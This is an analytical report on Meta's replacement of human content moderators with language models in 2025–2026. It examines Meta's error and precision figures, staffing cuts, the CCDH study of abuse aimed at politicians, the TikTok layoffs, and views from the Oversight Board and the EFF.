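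In early 2025, Meta was making limited use of language models to take items out of the reviewers' queue when a model was highly confident that they broke no rule. The invented platform flags 99,900 harmless posts and 8,000 hateful ones a day. A model that cleared 80% of the harmless posts and none of the hateful ones would reduce the number of moderators needed from 216 to 56. A model used this way can't remove harmless posts, but if it clears a hateful one by mistake, the post stays up without a moderator checking it.

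### The plan to replace reviewers

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside vendors that employ most of its moderators (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) mentions Accenture as one of these vendors. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta didn't say how many of its thousands of contract workers would lose their jobs.

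People were to keep writing the rules, training and testing the models, and making the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to compare each model with the company's most experienced reviewers and to let the model take over only once it had consistently beaten the existing systems in every test.

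Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a June Financial Times report that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta aimed to automate 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same report but dates the replacement of that first half to 2025.

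The title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) overstates Meta's aim, which is to automate 90% of review requests, not replace 90% of staff. If reviewers receive 900 routine requests that take 20 seconds each and 100 difficult ones that take three minutes each, automating the routine ones would remove 90% of the requests but only half of the work.

Cost may have been a motive. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) repeats the Financial Times' finding that Meta expected to save billions of dollars, which would help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied that this was the reason and pointed to better quality, though both could have been motives.

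The same article reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, then told employees to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. The tests on Bluesky posts showed that switching models can change many decisions even if the rule stays the same.

In May 2026 Meta also announced 8,000 cuts to its own staff, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC, an association that campaigns on internet rights, fears the consequences for countries where online hate has led to violence and where Meta's moderation was already weak. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. The plan covered Meta's workforce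 in general, so it reveals little about how well language models moderate, but it shows that the company can overestimate how soon AI will be able to replace people.

### What employees and users report

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess". According to their accounts, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the models often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and learned that they no longer existed.

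These employees know the system from the inside, but they gave no error rates. They may also notice the software's failures more than its successes because their colleagues have lost their jobs. Still, their complaints match those of other insiders, who told the Financial Times in June that the models blocked or hid harmless content and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism both times.

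Some prominent failures that autumn are much weaker evidence because none involved a language model misjudging hate speech. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings for about 90 minutes during a day of demonstrations. Meta's final explanation was that a security system had reacted to a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. In Brazil, President Lula's election campaign complained that Meta had limited the sharing of some posts and that its translation software had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Lula's opponent. Meta blamed technical errors. Facebook's mass removal of harmless links in March 2020 similarly concerned spam rather than hate speech.

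### The dispute at TikTok

TikTok has also cut moderation jobs. In 2025 its Berlin moderators went on strike over a plan to close their team of about 150 people, and that August TikTok told hundreds of employees in Britain that their jobs were at risk. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more AI. The Communication Workers Union replied that the AI was not ready. It also accused the company of trying to prevent staff from unionising, because the announcement came shortly before they were due to vote on recognising the union.

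TikTok planned to move some of the work to other offices and to contractors, so not all of these jobs went to software. In its defence, the company said that automated systems made more than 85% of its removals for rule-breaking. Like Facebook's proactive rate, that figure excludes any rule-breaking content that TikTok failed to remove.

### Meta's evidence that the models are better

The results Meta published in March 2026 did not cover hate speech. Its systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick users into revealing their login details, which no review team had caught before. User reports about impersonation of the most frequently imitated celebrities fell by more than 80%. The systems also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

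Only the last result directly compares software with reviewers on judging content, and it is probably weak evidence about hate speech. A system can expose an impersonator by checking facts such as who owns the real account, but no such fact settles whether a remark about washing one's hands is an attack.

Meta also said that the new systems covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. The 98% figure describes the models' coverage rather than their accuracy, so it does not contradict the employees who found them weak outside English.

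By June, Meta had a more general result, which it repeated to the Guardian in November. On average, its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, and neither has a baseline. On the invented platform, moderators who were wrong 10% of the time would remove 7,200 hateful posts and 9,990 harmless ones a day. A model that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer wrongful removals would remove 7,920 hateful posts and about 8,690 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 42% to 48%, but more than half of the removals would still be wrong.

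An average can also hide worse accuracy in one category. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 10 of them about hate speech. If the models make 20 mistakes about hate speech but only 67 others, the total falls by 13%, to 87, even though mistakes about hate speech have doubled. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but Meta's figures don't rule it out. It is also unclear which model the figures describe, since Meta was replacing Gemini with Muse Spark at about the time it first gave them.

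### Less than 0.1% removed by mistake

Meta claims that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts total removals at less than 1%. These two limits do not determine Meta's precision, the share of its removals that are correct. All three cases in this table satisfy both limits.

| Out of 100 billion items | Removed | Removed by mistake | Precision |
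|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 900 million | 90 million | 90% |
| Second case | 300 million | 90 million | 70% |
| Third case | 100 million | 90 million | 10% |

The same report gives precision separately, at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so the first case is the closest to what Meta measured. Meta put the figures at around 91% and 92% by the end of the first half of 2026. In December 2024, it had estimated that 80% to 90% of its removals were correct. If Meta used the same measure both times, its enforcement became more accurate as well as less frequent.

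But hate speech may have little effect on these averages. Facebook acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, about 108 times its total for hate speech. If the average covered only these two categories and half of the hate-speech removals were wrong, overall precision would be less than half a percentage point lower than if hate-speech removals were as accurate as spam removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) states that the metric covers "the majority of enforcement actions", which leaves it unclear how much of the spam is included.

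The best published sign that language models have improved enforcement on a live platform is a fall in views of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of all views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. In March, however, it had announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the fall may come from the new measurement method.

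For hate speech, this use of AI could also hide mistakes. If the model that removes posts doesn't detect an insult, a similar model that labels the sample will probably miss it too, and measured prevalence will stay low however often people see the insult. Having people label at least part of the sample would guard against this.

### Abuse of members of Congress

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. CCDH compared the six months before Meta's January 2025 changes with the six months after, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 to classify the comments. People checked the results and found them about 79% accurate.

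The Center for Countering Digital Hate stresses that violent threats and hate both quadrupled. Ynet reports those counts and a rise in total comments from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The rates in the table follow from these numbers.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
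| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 314 | about 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | about 1,090 | about 1,390 |

The number of abusive comments more than tripled, but their share of all comments rose by only about 28%. The share containing hate rose by about 70% and the share containing violent threats by about two thirds, while the share containing bullying did not rise. The counts matter more to the politicians who received the abuse, but the shares are fairer evidence about moderation, because more comments would bring more abuse even if Meta enforced its rules exactly as before.

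The models' errors don't explain the rise in hate unless they were much more frequent in the second period. Politics could account for some of it, since the first period included an election campaign and the second included the start of a new presidency. Meta had also begun to recommend more political posts, so more hostile strangers probably saw politicians' pages. The study can't separate these influences from the effect of weaker enforcement.

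According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" and that it could not address the study's claims because it had not received the report in advance. Ynet, however, cites a WIRED report that Meta had received specific examples of the comments.

Meta's prevalence figure doesn't refute the study. Comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so hate could increase there without changing the overall figure. Meta also measures prevalence against its current rule. Suppose 2 in 10,000 views broke the old rule before the change and 3 did afterwards, but the new rule permits one of those three. Measured prevalence would be 0.02% both times, even though users would see 50% more of what Meta used to forbid.

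Many of the comments CCDH highlighted reportedly disappeared shortly before it published the study. If Meta removed them, they probably broke its current rules as well, and the new rule can't be the only reason they had stayed up.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Meta changed its hate-speech rule and its enforcement at the same time in January 2025, so its removal figures can't show the effect of either change alone. Suppose a platform makes both changes and its daily removals of hate speech fall from 100 to 50. If the old enforcement system would have removed 60 posts a day under the new rule, the rule change accounts for 40 of the 50 fewer removals. If it would have removed 90, the rule change accounts for only 10, but the published totals would be the same.

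A platform can compare its old and new systems by running both on the same random sample of posts and having people label each post under both the old and new rules. This would also show whether the additional posts that stay up are permitted by the new rule or missed by the new system. Outsiders can't run this test because they have only the totals, while Meta has the old rule, the posts and probably the old software.

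The 2026 change should be easier to assess, because Meta says it isn't changing its Community Standards as a whole as part of it. But within a few months, Meta is cutting contractors, switching models and altering how it measures prevalence. If hate speech becomes more common on Facebook in 2027, the cause may be the models or having too few people left to correct them.

### Benefits that the critics accept

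The Oversight Board supports the use of language models under certain conditions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, expect that the models could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better to users, spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They worry that the models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, may be biased, and may not adapt quickly enough in a crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and to allow independent oversight.

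In October 2026 the Oversight Board announced that it was preparing guidance for the whole industry. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on what it learned. The Board should be able to judge the system better than other outsiders can, but they will be unable to check some of its conclusions unless Meta lets it publish the underlying results.

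The Board can also correct individual mistakes. In June 2026 it decided a case about a digitally created image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil, with a caption accusing Jews of blackmailing politicians. Meta acknowledges in *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) that it left the post up at first and removed it only when the Board raised the case. Because the Board examines cases one by one, it can correct only a very small share of Meta's mistakes.

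The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has long criticised platforms for removing lawful speech. In January 2025 it welcomed Meta's stated aim of making fewer wrongful removals, but then objected that the new rule would expose vulnerable people, including LGBTQ users, to more abuse. In April 2020 it had argued that platforms' emergency use of automation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Meta intends its present plan to be permanent. The company now publishes its overall precision, but not an error rate for hate speech or enough detail about its tests for others to repeat them.

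### How the situation differs from 2020

Large language models handle counterspeech and written exceptions far better than the classifiers of 2020, though they still make many mistakes on random posts. In 2020, the software that replaced a reviewer was often the same kind of classifier that had flagged the post, whereas a language model at least provides a second assessment.

Facebook could not always offer appeals in the spring of 2020. Meta now says that users can appeal and that people make the final decision when an appeal concerns a disabled account. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that users who had wrongly lost their accounts often encountered only more AI when they appealed. If this is common, Meta is not keeping its promise that people make the final decision.

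Appeals correct far fewer mistakes if a similar model decides them. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every author appeals. Moderators who are right 90% of the time would restore 900 of the posts, while a model that repeats its first mistake 80% of the time would restore only 200. With so few successful appeals, the original removals would look more accurate than they were. In 2020 the share of YouTube appeals that succeeded doubled, which was one of the few signs that its software was making more mistakes.

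The moderators will be harder to bring back. In 2020 Facebook kept paying its contract reviewers while they were at home, and most could work again within two months. Now Meta is letting contracts expire, and employees say whole teams have gone. To reverse course, it would have to find contractors again and train new people in its rules, including speakers of many languages. It can still assign the reviewers it has to urgent cases. During the Brazilian election, after a court ordered it to treat the candidates equally, Meta said people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a promise it has not made to ordinary users.

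The models also depend on the people they replace, because Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer new decisions to compare with the models' output.
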